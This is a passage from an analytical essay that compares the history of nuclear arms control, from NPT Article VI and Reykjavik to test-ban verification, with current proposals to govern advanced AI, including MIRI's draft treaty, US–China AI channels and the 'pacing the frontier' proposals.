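Article VI has mattered more as leverage. In 1995, when members had to decide whether to extend the treaty, the nuclear powers won an indefinite extension partly by promising to negotiate a test ban treaty by 1996, which they did. In 2000 they accepted thirteen benchmarks for disarmament. They met no more than four, according to *What's Next?*, an essay by Perkovich and Acton, nuclear policy specialists at the Carnegie Endowment. Perkovich and Acton think this failure strengthened other states' case for refusing stricter inspections.

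Frank Miller, a former Pentagon official, doubts that disarmament helps prevent proliferation, noting that North Korea built and tested a bomb while the nuclear powers were cutting their forces. Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, adds that leaders who call for disarmament in public almost never raise it when they meet the head of a nuclear-armed state. Perkovich and Acton reply that these leaders say in private that they expect to be dismissed and don't want to put other business at risk. Their claim is also narrower than the one Miller attacks. They argue that disarmament would not change the mind of a determined proliferator, but that it makes the large majority of the treaty's ordinary members more willing to help enforce it against one.

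Perkovich and Acton's historical evidence for this is suggestive at best. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa gave up nuclear weapons or weapons programmes around the time of the big American and Soviet reductions, and Perkovich and Acton argue that the reductions helped create norms that encouraged them to do so. They concede that domestic change was the main cause in Argentina and Brazil, and that South Africa's external threats had disappeared with the Cold War.

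### The zero option and Reykjavik

On November 18, 1981, President Reagan offered to cancel the deployment of 572 American missiles in Western Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped all its missiles of similar range. Because the Soviet missiles were already in place and the American ones were not, many observers thought he had designed this "zero option" to be refused. Soviet negotiators refused it and walked out in November 1983, when the first American missiles arrived. Four years later Mikhail Gorbachev accepted much the same terms in the INF Treaty, under which the Soviet Union scrapped more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

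Zero was useful here because the two sides had no permitted number to negotiate and, once the elimination was complete, finding a single missile would prove a violation. But the same offer had produced no agreement before Gorbachev took power in 1985, so the change of leader probably mattered more than the offer. Others credit the American deployment, which gave Moscow something to bargain for.

The zero option covered only one class of missile, but at Reykjavik, on October 11 and 12, 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons. The talks collapsed because Gorbachev wanted to confine research on Reagan's planned missile shield to the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan would not agree. But their advisers had agreed overnight on the ceilings for warheads and delivery vehicles that became the central limits of START I.

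Four American statesmen later wrote that Reagan and Gorbachev had succeeded in "turning the arms race on its head" at Reykjavik, even though they failed to agree on abolition. Both leaders had already endorsed the idea of halving their strategic forces in Geneva a year earlier, so the ceilings did not depend on abolition. The steepest American cuts came under George H. W. Bush, who did not share Reagan's dream of abolition. The stockpile fell from about 22,000 warheads in 1989 to about 13,700 in 1992, as the Soviet bloc fell apart. Reagan's goal helps to explain why he was willing to discuss such large reductions with Gorbachev, but the end of the Cold War explains more of what followed.

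### The Freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, drafted a call for a freeze, under which both superpowers would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She saw this as a first step toward much deeper disarmament, but anyone could understand the demand to stop. On June 12, 1982, up to a million people demonstrated in New York. That autumn voters approved the freeze in eight of the nine states that held a referendum on it, and in May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution in favour by 278 votes to 149.

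No government adopted the freeze, and the Soviet stockpile kept growing until 1986. The historian Lawrence Wittner nevertheless credits the peace movements of these years with pushing Reagan toward negotiation. Reagan's own horror of nuclear war predated the movement, and he was also worried by how badly a NATO exercise in November 1983 had frightened some Soviet officials. All of these influenced Reagan within about three years, and nobody can cleanly separate their effects. The Freeze probably made it politically harder to have no arms control policy but had little influence on what the policy was.

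### Four statesmen and a mountain

The goal gained much less likely advocates on January 4, 2007, when George Shultz, William Perry, Henry Kissinger and Sam Nunn called for a world free of nuclear weapons in the *Wall Street Journal*. Shultz and Kissinger had been Republican secretaries of state, Perry a Democratic defence secretary, and Nunn a Democratic senator who chaired the Armed Services Committee. They thought deterrence was becoming more dangerous and less effective as more states acquired the bomb and terrorists looked for one. Their article listed eight steps, including longer warning times before launch, further reductions, and an end to the production of bomb material. Shultz, Perry and colleagues' *Toward a World without Nuclear Weapons* (2024) reprints it with three later articles.

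They insisted that other countries would not see the steps as "fair or urgent" without the goal, and that nobody would think the goal realistic without the steps. In *The Mountaintop*, a speech he gave in Oslo in 2008, Nunn argued that the United States cannot protect itself without these steps, cannot take them without other countries' cooperation, and cannot get that cooperation without offering the hope of an eventual end to nuclear weapons. In their second article, in January 2008, the four compared the goal to the top of a very tall mountain, hidden from where the world then stood. Even without seeing the summit, governments could tell that they were heading downhill and could look for a path to higher ground from which the summit might become visible.

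The article did well politically. The Stanley Center, a policy organisation in Iowa, wrote in *Overcoming Nuclear Dangers* that the article had given nuclear disarmament "unprecedented legitimacy". Both presidential candidates in 2008, John McCain and Barack Obama, endorsed Reagan's vision of a nuclear-free world, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Nuclear Security Project* (2021) records. Obama committed the United States to seeking such a world in a speech in Prague on April 5, 2009, and he and President Medvedev signed New START there a year later.

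Both governments would probably have negotiated a replacement for START I whatever they thought about abolition, because the treaty and its inspections were due to expire in December 2009. *Assessing Nuclear Competitions in the 21st Century* (2010) offers another explanation for the change in American policy: the old bipartisan consensus on what nuclear weapons were for had broken down by 2005, which left room for a new idea.

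The warhead numbers are also weak evidence that the goal of abolition made a difference. Under George W. Bush, who never campaigned for abolition, the American stockpile fell from about 10,500 warheads in 2001 to about 5,300 in 2008. Under Obama, who did campaign for it, the stockpile fell to about 4,000 by 2016. Bush had the easier task, since he was retiring surplus Cold War weapons, while Obama offered a further cut of up to a third in 2013 and Russia turned it down. Even so, a president's belief in abolition is a poor predictor of how many warheads will be cut. Of the other steps on the 2007 list, the clearest success was securing and removing bomb material, through a series of summits between 2010 and 2016. The test ban treaty is still not in force, states still produce bomb material, and no agreement covers short-range weapons.

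People who shared the goal of eliminating nuclear weapons could still disagree about which steps led toward it. To win Senate approval for New START, Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex. Many disarmament campaigners saw that as a step away from the goal. But Shultz and colleagues, who also supported the goal, had asked for more money for the weapons laboratories in January 2010. They argued that confidence in the remaining weapons matters more as their number falls, and that verifying a world without them would take the same expertise.

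### The 2017 ban treaty

Some states without nuclear weapons stopped waiting for the nuclear-armed states to disarm. On July 7, 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans members from developing, possessing, using or threatening to use them. It entered into force in January 2021. More than 70 states have joined, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has.

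The treaty's supporters never expected those states to sign at once. They hoped to make the weapons disreputable first, as earlier campaigns had done with landmines and cluster bombs, so that shame and domestic pressure would eventually lead the states to sign. The Loop's *Disarming deterrence and abolishing nuclear weapons* describes a 2025 report in which members of the treaty attack deterrence as a system built on fear. The campaign behind the treaty now urges supporters to press nuclear-armed governments and their allies to defend deterrence in public.

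So far the nuclear-armed states have not changed course. China has more than doubled its arsenal since 2017, when it had about 270 warheads, probably more because of American forces and missile defences than because of the treaty. Supporters can fairly answer that stigma takes decades to build. But a ban that the nuclear-armed states have not joined can influence them only through its legitimacy, because it cannot subject them to limits or inspections.

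### Distraction or necessity

In *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, published in August 2008, Perkovich and Acton tried to treat abolition as a practical problem by examining what governments would have to settle just before and just after the last warhead was gone. The Carnegie Endowment then gathered seventeen replies from around the world. *Is Exploring Abolition a Distraction or a Necessity?* (Perkovich and Acton, 2010) later summarized the main dispute, which was over whether thinking about the endpoint helps with the next step.

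James Doyle, then at Los Alamos, gave the most useful version of the argument that the goal of abolition can be a distraction, because he supported abolition himself. In *Eyes on the Prize*, he wanted the United States and Russia to go below 1,000 warheads each, to declare that nuclear weapons existed only to deter nuclear attack, and to secure their stocks against terrorists. These measures are consistent with abolition, but none depends on it. Perkovich and Acton had written that the nuclear-armed states could not collectively envisage a ban until the conflicts over Taiwan, Kashmir and Palestine were settled or at least stable. Doyle feared that working backward from abolition in this way would give states excuses not to begin disarming.

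Jonathan Schell, an American writer who had argued for abolition since the 1980s, thought that without this goal, governments would never find the will to go beyond half-measures. He imagined all the nuclear-armed states committed to abolition and backed by everyone else, with enough combined power to overwhelm the few holdouts. He too complained about the attention paid to security obstacles, which he thought weakened the vision.

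Achilles Zaluar, a Brazilian diplomat, proposed a middle course in which states would commit firmly to Article VI but aim first for a few hundred warheads worldwide, kept in the background of international politics. That would take at least a decade and bring many of abolition's benefits without its dangers. Harald Müller, a German political scientist, argued that nobody can plan the whole route in advance, because each step changes what is possible next. His example was the 1986 Stockholm agreement, which let foreign observers watch Soviet military exercises and began a process that ended in German unification.

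Müller's example is a good argument for step-by-step diplomacy but a weaker one for distant goals, since nobody in Stockholm predicted that the process would end in unification. Perkovich and Acton concede that small steps can do a great deal of good without a final goal, and claim only that keeping abolition in mind "helps more than it hurts". The cases above support roughly that claim and no stronger one. The goal seems to help most when a government needs something from countries that resent its privileges. It adds little between two governments that both want the same reduction.

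### The danger near zero

Few people in the debate asked whether a world without nuclear weapons would be safe. Thomas Schelling, an economist who had helped to create the theory of nuclear deterrence, took up that question in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (Schelling, 2009). He accepted that deep reductions made sense and that the abstract goal of abolition might help to motivate them, but he wanted someone to show that a world with no nuclear weapons would be safer than one with some.

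His argument starts from what it means to "have" the bomb. A state that has dismantled its weapons still has the scientists and the designs, and probably some hidden material, since enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in his freezer. Having the bomb is therefore a matter of how many weapons a government could produce and how soon. The United States needed about five years to build its first two, while a country that had built them before might need a few weeks.

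Suppose that a major war then seems likely. Each former nuclear power has to assume that the others will start rebuilding their weapons, so each starts too. The first to finish can destroy its rivals' facilities or demand their surrender. All of them would therefore keep plans for rapid rearmament ready even in peacetime, along with lists of targets in each other's countries. Every crisis would become a nuclear crisis in what Schelling called "a nervous world".

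Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, objected that the argument relies on nuclear weapons being so powerful that no government in a serious crisis could resist them. Schelling's own evidence partly supports this objection, since he lists wars, including Korea, Vietnam and the Falklands, in which one side had nuclear weapons and did not use them. But none of those wars threatened the survival of the nuclear-armed state, and Schelling was worried about wars that would. A better reply is that governments would never reach zero unless other things changed too. Shultz and colleagues wrote in 2011 that a world without nuclear weapons "will not simply be today's world minus nuclear weapons". That is plausible, but it makes the safety of zero depend on politics rather than on the weapons, so zero would be safe mainly in a world that has stopped planning for major war.

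### A goal for AI

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, at least until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and there is strong public support. Its first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Tens of thousands of people added their names within days.

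Little research compares a declared goal like this with the nuclear ones, so the parallels are inferences. The statement seems most like the Freeze in form, since anyone can understand the demand. Its mix of signatories resembles the alliance of 2007, but few of them have run a country's defence or diplomacy. Shultz and Kissinger had, which is largely why they persuaded sceptics. The statement also lacks a list of steps, which by Nunn's reasoning makes it hard for a government to treat the goal as realistic.

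A month later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried to supply the missing mechanisms with a draft agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* as an "end goal" for AI governance, and they acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. The agreement would halt progress toward superintelligence, potentially for decades, while leaving existing models in use.

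The United States and China would lead the agreement. Any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. This is a severe limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the ceiling, and by 2025 about thirty models had used more than ten times the ceiling. States would also have to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in total, into monitored facilities. Sixteen chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about five years to reach the ceiling, so someone who stayed under the cluster limit could not easily break the training limit in secret. The same chips could reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days, so the monitoring threshold would be much easier to evade.

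### What the draft takes from nuclear treaties

The draft has fifteen articles, and its drafters cite precedents for most of them. The table combines the precedents in MIRI's *Summary* with those in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the draft on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

| Article | Rule for AI | Precedents cited |
|---|---|---|
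| I | No member develops superintelligence or lets anyone in its territory do so | NPT, Article I |
| II, IV | Definitions; limits on training | 1963 test ban; START I; 1922 Washington Naval Treaty |
| III | A governing council and a technical body | IAEA; the chemical weapons inspectorate |
| V | Large chip clusters only in declared, monitored sites | START I |
| VI | Monitoring of chip factories and sales | IAEA reactor monitoring; INF inspections at factory gates |
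| VII | Checks on what the chips are doing | START I exchange of missile-test data; IAEA cameras |
| VIII, IX | Limits on research, and checks on researchers | US Atomic Energy Act of 1946; a centre that gave Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work |
| X | Whistleblower channels, short-notice inspections, use of national intelligence | Chemical Weapons Convention; nuclear arms treaties; IAEA |
| XI | Five days to answer an inquiry about compliance | Chemical Weapons Convention |
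| XII | Sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military action | UN Charter, Chapter VII |
| XIII | Secure testing of new models to update the limits | IAEA technical reports |
| XIV | Amendments, and a review conference every three years | NPT; Chemical Weapons Convention |

Article XV covers withdrawal, which requires twelve months' notice, compared with three in the NPT.

The draft borrows most closely from nuclear arms control where it deals with physical things. A chip cluster in a declared building resembles the missiles at declared bases that START I covered. The parallel is weakest for research. The main precedent for Articles VIII and IX is an American law that let one government keep its own nuclear secrets, and no nuclear arms treaty has tried to stop scientists in rival countries from discovering better methods. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think they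 have no choice, because better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit would achieve what takes about 240 times as much computing today.

The draft also changes the NPT's bargain. No country has superintelligence, so the treaty doesn't have to let any country keep it, and the prohibition in its Article I would bind the United States and China as much as Kenya. That removes the grievance that the NPT's Article VI was meant to address. But the draft creates another, because the two leading powers would run the system. The earlier version had a fifteen-member council that decided most questions by majority vote, while the November version starts with a council of only the United States and China, each with a veto. Scher and colleagues think this reflects real power and keeps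 the agreement flexible, and they would offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure in return for joining. If the nuclear case is any guide, those states will also want a commitment about the future, perhaps a say in when the halt ends and a share in whatever comes after it, but the summary includes neither.

The drafters disagree about whether to begin with smaller steps. Scher and colleagues propose a staged path that begins with transparency and confidence-building and works up to the full agreement, as arms control did. Those who drafted the earlier version advise on the book's website against starting with smaller steps that leave research running, because they think the situation is already out of hand.

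### Where the AI goal differs

Nuclear abolition would require governments to give up weapons they own and have built their defence around. A ban on superintelligence would require them not to build something that doesn't exist, which should be easier, as it was when they agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. But Schelling's problem would arise at the start of the ban, whereas with nuclear weapons it would arise at the end of disarmament. Under the MIRI draft, the chips and the people who know how to use them would still be there on the first day of the halt. If a state seized a monitored data centre with 100,000 chips, each sustaining the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second assumed above, it could complete a run a hundred times the limit in about a month. Nobody knows whether a run of that size would produce superintelligence, but the state's rivals could not safely assume that it wouldn't.

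Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a short breakout time. They write that destroying the chips and the factories that make them might lengthen it to a decade or more, but that they kept both because people would want to keep using existing AI. They rely instead on good verification and a firm response. Schelling would presumably have asked for a detailed account of the first weeks of a crisis in which Washington and Beijing each suspected the other of preparing to restart.

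Abolition is also meant to be permanent, whereas both the statement and the draft would allow superintelligence once certain conditions are met. This lets people sign who want the technology eventually but not yet, but it also means the goal gives less guidance on what to do in the meantime. With nuclear weapons, reducing their number is at least roughly the right direction. A government that wants superintelligence to arrive safely has to decide whether, say, a large new programme of experiments on advanced models would bring safe superintelligence closer or hasten the danger, and researchers who share the goal will disagree.

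Many people do not share the goal of banning superintelligence. Even Tertrais, who defends nuclear deterrence, accepted that the nuclear powers have a duty to pursue disarmament. No such duty exists for AI, and leading companies say openly that they intend to build superintelligence. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders wanted an international authority so that the work could go ahead under supervision. Others would settle for slowing development. A goal can only lend legitimacy to small steps if the countries taking part accept it. An American or Chinese official who justified a chip registry as a step toward a ban might therefore lose supporters who would have backed the registry for its own sake. For now, Doyle's approach may suit AI better, which is to choose measures that are worth having whether or not a ban ever comes and to check that they do not rule one out.

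That approach may be too slow if the people who drafted the ban are right about timing. Nunn told his audience in Oslo that there was time to work out how to reach the summit because the first part of the climb was so long. Scher and colleagues cite forecasters whose median dates for AI taking over AI research range from 2028 to 2033. The zero option took six years to become a treaty, even though it covered missiles that both sides already knew how to count.

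## Choosing the first steps and their order

Governments that cannot get a large agreement can try to work up to one. In nuclear arms control this happened in roughly four stages. The rivals opened channels for talking in a crisis, their scientists worked out how to measure what a treaty might limit, the governments agreed on narrow limits, and eventually they cut their arsenals. Each stage required a larger concession than the last. A hotline requires none, a joint experiment lets foreigners onto a test site, a cap rules out weapons a country planned to build, and a reduction destroys weapons it has already paid for.

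Nobody planned this sequence, and parts of it happened out of order. Scientists from both blocs met to discuss monitoring a test ban in 1958, five years before the hotline was set up. The history can show which later steps used something from earlier ones, but it can't show that the steps had to come in this order.

### From the hotline to START I

During the Cuban missile crisis, a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about twelve hours to reach President Kennedy. The two governments signed the hotline agreement on June 20, 1963, and the line was working by the end of August. It was a teleprinter link, not a telephone, which gave leaders time to translate and think. They first made serious use of it during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS *Liberty*, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft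 heading for the area were going to help the ship, not to join the war.

The hotline limited no weapons, but later agreements needed channels like it. In 1971 the two sides promised to tell each other immediately about any accident or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and start a war. In 1988 they opened permanently staffed Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which handled the routine notices that the INF Treaty and START I required, such as notice that a missile had left its base.

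The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 left out the tests that were hard to check. Explosions in the air, under water or in space can be detected from far away, but an underground explosion can look like an earthquake. The two sides could not agree on how many inspections this required. Washington wanted seven a year and Khrushchev offered three, according to an article on the defence website War on the Rocks. Once they had set underground tests aside, the negotiators in Moscow finished in ten days.

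SALT I, in 1972, also did without inspectors. Each side counted the other's silos and submarines using satellites and other remote instruments, known as national technical means, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide things from them. They also set up a commission where they could raise complaints in private. The Soviet delegation still would not say how many missiles the USSR had, so the talks relied on American figures for both sides. When the Soviets supplied their own numbers for SALT II, one of their negotiators remarked that he had just repealed four hundred years of Russian history.

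SALT II never entered into force, because President Carter asked the Senate to put it aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but the START negotiators reused many of its definitions and counting rules. The INF Treaty added on-site inspections, and START I extended them to long-range missiles. The American and Soviet presidents signed START I in July 1991, 28 years after the hotline was set up.

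Earlier agreements gave later negotiators working methods, common definitions and people who knew their counterparts, but they did not make anyone want to agree. The INF Treaty's inspections built on a good deal of earlier practice, but they became possible because Gorbachev dropped his predecessors' objection to foreign inspectors.

### Two decades of practice with seismometers

Technical work often started well before there was any prospect of a treaty. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could share seismic recordings to detect underground nuclear explosions. Seismologists from both blocs took part. Their mandate was limited to designing ways to collect and exchange data. They did not discuss whether to ban tests, and they left each government to decide whether a particular tremor was a nuclear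 explosion.

The group ran three large trials. In 1984, 37 countries sent in basic measurements, such as a wave's arrival time, from 75 stations over the telegraph network that weather services used. In 1991, participants exchanged full recordings of ground movement and processed them at four experimental centres. In the last trial, from January 1995, stations sent data to a single prototype centre near Washington, much of it continuously.

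For most of this time the scientists had no treaty to work toward. The Reagan administration gave up on test ban talks in 1982, but American scientists stayed in the group. When negotiations on a comprehensive ban opened in January 1994, the diplomats could start from a prototype monitoring system, and they finished in under three years. The treaty's sensor network grew out of the group's design.

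This is good evidence that technical preparation saves time once governments want a treaty, but weak evidence that it makes them want one. Moscow, Washington and Paris had all stopped testing by the end of 1992, and the end of the Cold War explains that better than seismology does. Technical agreement alone had achieved little after an earlier conference. In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries took seven weeks to agree on a control system with about 170 land stations and ten on ships. Within months the United States presented new data suggesting that the system would miss more explosions than the experts had thought, and the political talks never recovered from the dispute.

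### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 not to test nuclear weapons above 150 kilotons. The United States did not ratify the treaty for sixteen years, largely because the two sides disagreed about how to measure an explosion. The Reagan administration suspected that some Soviet tests had been too large and wanted to put its own instruments next to the explosions. Soviet officials preferred to rely on distant seismometers.

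In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try both methods on one real explosion in each country. The American test took place in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and the Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on September 14. Panda and McKeon reproduce a photograph of the two countries' flags flying side by side over the Nevada site.

For the close-in method, a team drilled a second hole about eleven metres from the one containing the bomb and lowered a cable into it. The explosion's shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up. Instruments at the surface sent electrical pulses down the cable and timed the echoes from the crushed end to measure how fast the shock was moving through the rock. A bigger explosion drives a faster shock, so the team could work out the yield from the speed.

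The seismic method relies on a formula of roughly this form:

magnitude ≈ *a* + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons).

The constant *a* depends on the local rock. Nevada lies above hot rock that absorbs much of the signal, so its constant is about 0.35 lower than Semipalatinsk's. Anyone who used the Nevada constant for a Soviet test would overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or nearly three, and a legal 120-kiloton test would look like an illegal one of about 350 kilotons. American analysts already corrected for part of this difference but disagreed about how large the correction should be. At Semipalatinsk they could at last compare the seismic signal with a yield measured on site. The result supported the seismologists who thought the Soviet Union had been keeping at least approximately to the limit.

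In June 1990 the two presidents signed new verification rules that allowed both methods, and the treaty entered into force that December. The Soviet Union had already carried out its last nuclear test in October, so the rules hardly mattered by then, and American teams never used the cable method on a Soviet test under the treaty. Supporters of a complete test ban had complained for years that the argument over measurement was a way of delaying it. They had a point, since a ban on all tests would not have required measuring yields. But the experiment took nine months from the decision to the second explosion, and it settled a technical question that had blocked a signed treaty for more than a decade.

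In a similar experiment for AI, American and Chinese engineers might measure one training run in each country, using both their own sensors and readings from the chips, and compare the results with a known total. The experiment would show whose method works, which neither side can establish convincingly alone, and it would not commit either government to a limit.

### What small steps can cost

The worst thing about the 1963 test ban was that testing continued underground. About seven in ten of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place after the treaty. The American military chiefs gave their support in exchange for a promise of a vigorous underground testing programme. In 1972 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, similarly tied his support for SALT I to money for a new submarine and a new bomber.

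SALT I also limited the number of missiles but not the number of warheads each could carry. Both sides were learning to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. This made a first strike more tempting, since one missile with ten warheads might destroy several missiles still in their silos. In 1970 the United States offered to ban the testing and deployment of such missiles, but insisted on inspections that Moscow was almost certain to refuse. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment but not testing, which would have let it catch up on the testing the Americans had already done. Neither side accepted the other's offer, and by the end of the decade each had thousands more long-range warheads. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of these missiles.

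A small agreement can also weaken the demand for a large one. American protest against nuclear weapons faded soon after the Partial Test Ban Treaty was signed in 1963. The historian Paul Boyer attributed this partly to the impression that the danger had lessened and partly to the Vietnam War, which drew activists away. In 1976 Alva Myrdal, the Swedish diplomat and disarmament negotiator, accused both superpowers of using partial agreements to look busy while they continued the arms race.

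Defenders of the 1963 treaty answer that a complete ban was not achievable then, because the American and Soviet governments had already failed to agree on inspections. The treaty did end American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere, and levels of radioactive fallout dropped within a few years. It also left a complete ban possible later. The parties declared in the preamble that they wanted to end all test explosions, and other states kept reminding them of this until they negotiated the ban of 1996. This is a fair reply about what was possible in 1963, but 33 years was a long time to wait for the complete ban.

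The reply is weaker for SALT I. A ban on multiple warheads would have been much easier before either side had finished testing them, and there was no equally good chance later. In the 1993 START II treaty, the two presidents agreed to remove such warheads from land-based missiles, but the treaty never took effect. Anyone choosing a narrow limit should therefore ask where effort will shift once the limit is in place, and whether it leaves out something that it will soon be too late to control.

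Both problems could arise in AI. Developers who could not train larger models would put more effort into better algorithms, which is why the MIRI drafters wanted to restrict research as well. A rule that covered only public releases would encourage companies to keep their strongest models for internal use, where they could still help build their successors. An alert channel would probably cause no such shift, because it would not restrict any activity.

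### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first agreement between American and Chinese leaders on AI and nuclear weapons. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American arms control officials, Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, treat it as only a starting point. AI could also be used in early warning systems, or to prepare the advice a president receives in the last minutes before a decision, and a human could then keep formal control while depending heavily on its output. Perry World House adds that governments have found it fairly easy to reject the idea of an algorithm launching nuclear weapons by itself, but have not made formal commitments against it.

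Under President Trump the talks widened to AI in general. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two delegations discussed a protocol to keep terrorists and criminals from exploiting the most powerful models, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Treasury Secretary Bessent said then that China was interested because the United States was ahead. On September 20 he proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng at a meeting in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the Americans kept export controls on chips out of the discussion.

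The two governments announced the result after Xi's visit to Washington later that week. They agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House called the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the Chinese government called it AI. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), published by ABC News.

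The 1971 U.S.-Soviet promise to report nuclear accidents is a closer model for an AI alert channel than the hotline. Soviet and American officers guarded the weapons and would have known about an accident. An AI incident, however, is likely to start inside a company, so a government needs a way to learn of it before it can warn anyone else. It also needs to know what counts as an incident. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government will also be tempted to delay reporting a serious failure, because the report would show its rival something about what its models can do.

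In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge of them, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported. He also warned both countries to "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS*, and ruled out slowing American AI. No report of the promised November session seems to have appeared by early December.

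Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and Bessent said the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. His account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) leaves the scope unclear. He said at one point that humans should take part in "any military decisions" the technology makes, but at another he mentioned only major military actions. The difference is large because air defences and drones already make many small decisions faster than a person could. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

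Lonergan argues that the September measures are not arms control, because they restrain neither country and come with no verification or enforcement. She classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting arms. That seems right, but it doesn't make them a bad beginning, since the hotline limited nothing either. The hotline did, however, have a specified route, equipment and operators within ten weeks of the signing, while neither government had published any of these details for the AI channel seven weeks after its announcement.

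### The pacing proposals

Employees and executives of AI companies have meanwhile asked for something closer to a limit. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 people at the leading American laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories wrote that AI research might soon be automated, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support international work on technical and institutional ways to deliberately slow automated AI research if that became necessary.

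The letter did not call for a slowdown yet. This helped bring in senior people who disagree about the danger, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the wording was too soft. He objected in particular to the mention of security measures and oversight, which in his view would be useless against an AI rapidly improving itself, and he feared readers would think ordinary precautions would be enough. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, replied that the vagueness was deliberate and worth it for the signatures.

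Their disagreement resembles the one about the 1963 test ban, except that the signatories asked for preparation and left open what should follow. Such a request is less likely to reduce the pressure for a larger agreement, because nobody can mistake it for a solution. The government could still fail to act on it.

Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since the summer and that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities, so that work on the risks could keep up. His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), set out principles for American legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, counts five:

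- developers would have to assess the risks of their models;
- outsiders would test the models and audit the companies;
- evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees;
- a speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without pause;
- the government would have power to pace the frontier as a whole, including by blocking risky training.

The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause. Of all the proposals here, the speed limit comes closest to what the SALT negotiators failed to do with multiple warheads, which was to limit a dangerous capability before anyone fully had it. But it would govern only American companies, and a Chinese developer could use those 60 to 90 days to catch up. An American law could still help diplomacy by showing how such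 a rule works and giving evaluators practice, but it would be unilateral until Beijing matched it.

Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, objects to who is making the proposals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public. He does not think the industry should police itself. A rival government could raise the same objection, as Moscow did in 1946, suspecting that the leader wants a slowdown now because it is ahead. The proposals may still be good, but this suspicion is a reason for someone other than the leading company to write the rules and choose the evaluators.

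### An exchange of experts

Panda and McKeon suggest a more modest start. Their advice to people working on AI verification begins with its purpose, which is to leave both sides less to guess about. A government that knows little about a rival's capabilities tends to plan for the worst, and its preparations then frighten the rival. Panda and McKeon also warn that definitions and mechanics are tedious but critical. SALT I, for example, restricted "heavy" missiles, but the two sides never agreed on what "heavy" meant. When the Soviet Union deployed a much larger replacement for one of its light missiles, American critics accused it of cheating.

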